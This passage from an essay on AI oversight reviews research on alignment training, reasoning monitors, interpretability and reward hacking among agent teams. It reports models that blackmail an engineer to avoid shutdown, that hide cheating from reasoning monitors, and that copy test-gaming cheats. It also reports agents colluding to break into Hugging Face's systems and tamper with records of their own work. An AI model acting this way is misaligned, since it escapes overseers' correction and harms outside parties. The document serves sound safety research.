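A developer can't train an AI system on every situation it will face, so good behaviour has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

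Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, which reduced its rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included an explanation of the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit.

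Training directly on situations like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Such training could make matters worse, because a developer who relied on the test would no longer be warned about the misbehaviour that remained.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice, then revise it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. The model trained on the revised answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the answers weren't revised. Claude Sonnet 4 often failed the tests itself, so a model's flaws don't have to pass to its successors, at least when people supply a clear standard and the model isn't trying to undermine it. If Claude Sonnet 4 had been trying to undermine the standard, it could have revised the answers to look good while teaching something else.

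In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This need not contradict the May findings, which came from older models and a few kinds of test, but it suggests that developers can't yet count on such training to work in the unfamiliar situations a take-off would create.

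### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers also need to notice when alignment training has failed. One way is to monitor a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI does, and a less capable model can do this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o look for cheating in the reasoning of OpenAI's stronger o3-mini. This could be far more effective than monitoring only o3-mini's actions.

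Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning shows what the model intends to do. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries not to reward or penalise its models for the content of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the method promising but imperfect.

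Pachocki gives three reasons why the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The last problem may be the hardest to fix because it results from better pretraining, which developers want for other reasons.

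Pachocki also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If he is right, a new model can be both safer and harder to monitor, which doesn't fully fit either loop. But worse monitoring also makes it harder to tell whether a model is safer. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

The automated safety research depends on the same kind of monitoring. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, for cheating, and it found 39 cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that these were most of the cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

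### Looking inside

Researchers could rely less on a model's written reasoning if they could read its internal activity directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model each have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Researchers had widely believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers this important work but doesn't think it means that researchers will soon understand whole networks, let alone align them. Knowing what each neuron does doesn't tell overseers whether the model as a whole is misbehaving.

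Anthropic's interpretability team has become less ambitious about fully explaining a model's mechanisms. In the December update, Lindsey says that this has proved difficult and that the team will focus on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change.

Anthropic's team has found it feasible to translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools. But the team says the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They may improve soon enough to make up for less informative written reasoning, though a fast take-off could begin before the 18 months are over.

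### How misbehaviour spreads

Automated research will involve large teams of AI agents, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately instead coordinated, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on a milder kind of misbehaviour, with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told them not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. Working alone, agents cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw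 only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating programs, but 34% of the agents who then saw one of these programs cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating could therefore spread even in a company that reviewed each agent's work accurately, if other agents could see the rejected work.

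Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the teammate's cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. When a team had one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody gave a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

The choice of model also mattered greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so the ranking may depend on the task.

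These experiments show cheating spreading between agents that work at the same time. The bad loop requires flaws to spread from one generation to the next, and the evidence for that is weaker. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%). But notes don't change a model the way training does, and Vaid did not test what happens when accepted cheats end up in a successor's training data.

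### When checking is easier than producing

Oversight has the best chance of keeping up where checking an answer takes people much less work than producing it. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof, however clever or untrustworthy its author. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted proved, but that may take an hour even if the proof would have taken them years.

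Some safety research is also easier to check than to produce. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect checking to get harder if developers reward research agents only for good scores, because the agents might then find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow. Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science". Developers could train the agents to explain themselves clearly. Chen and colleagues already made theirs write a short paper on each method before they saw its results.

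The most important question is probably whether a system would still behave well if it were powerful enough to take over. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can safely run that test. An AI that does research could argue convincingly but wrongly that a successor is safe, and people might have no better way to judge the argument than by how convincing it is. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure.

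Slow tests can also hold back alignment research. Each method in Chen and colleagues' main experiment needed about 30 minutes of training, so five agents working in parallel could train 150 versions in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, testing 150 versions five at a time would take three months. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could keep improving but still fall behind capabilities.

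Anthropic hopes to get round the problem by starting with tasks that people can check. If agents found a reliable way for weak models to supervise strong ones, developers could use it to train AI systems to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a research plan is sensible. This would work only if the method carried over from checkable tasks to vaguer ones. The drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code shows that a method can become much less effective even when moved between two checkable tasks.

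### What would show the good loop winning

A fall in reported misbehaviour wouldn't be enough to show that oversight is keeping up. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of its runs and monitors catch half of those, so the company reports 2%. If the next model misbehaves in 8% of its runs but monitors catch only an eighth of those, the company reports 1%, even though the rate of misbehaviour has doubled.

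To avoid this mistake, developers could measure the monitors separately. One team could secretly give a model a flaw, such as a habit of weakening security code, and another could try to find it with a fixed amount of time and computing power. If the second team found a growing share of the planted flaws over several generations of models, that would be good evidence that understanding was keeping up. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the trend would be more informative than the share found in any one model.

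*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a score for how well monitors can use a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI has begun to study how that score changes as models get more training and more time to think. In the good loop, the score would hold steady or rise as models became more capable, or monitors that read models' internal activity would make up for any fall.

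A third measurement would be how far ahead of its overseer a system can be before oversight stops working. Anthropic could repeat the Sonnet 5 experiment with overseers that were five, ten and 20 points behind, and judge the results with audits the overseers had never seen. If oversight worked across a ten-point gap, the overseer could be more than eight months behind at the recent pace of progress, but would have to be less than four weeks behind if AI progressed ten times as fast.

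Researchers could also test inheritance directly by letting a model with a known flaw help train a small successor, then measuring whether the flaw weakened or strengthened over several generations. Using small models would make this cheap and fairly safe to try before companies let their most capable systems do the same work. If the flaw faded even when the first model was trying to preserve it, that would be much stronger evidence for the good loop than any so far.
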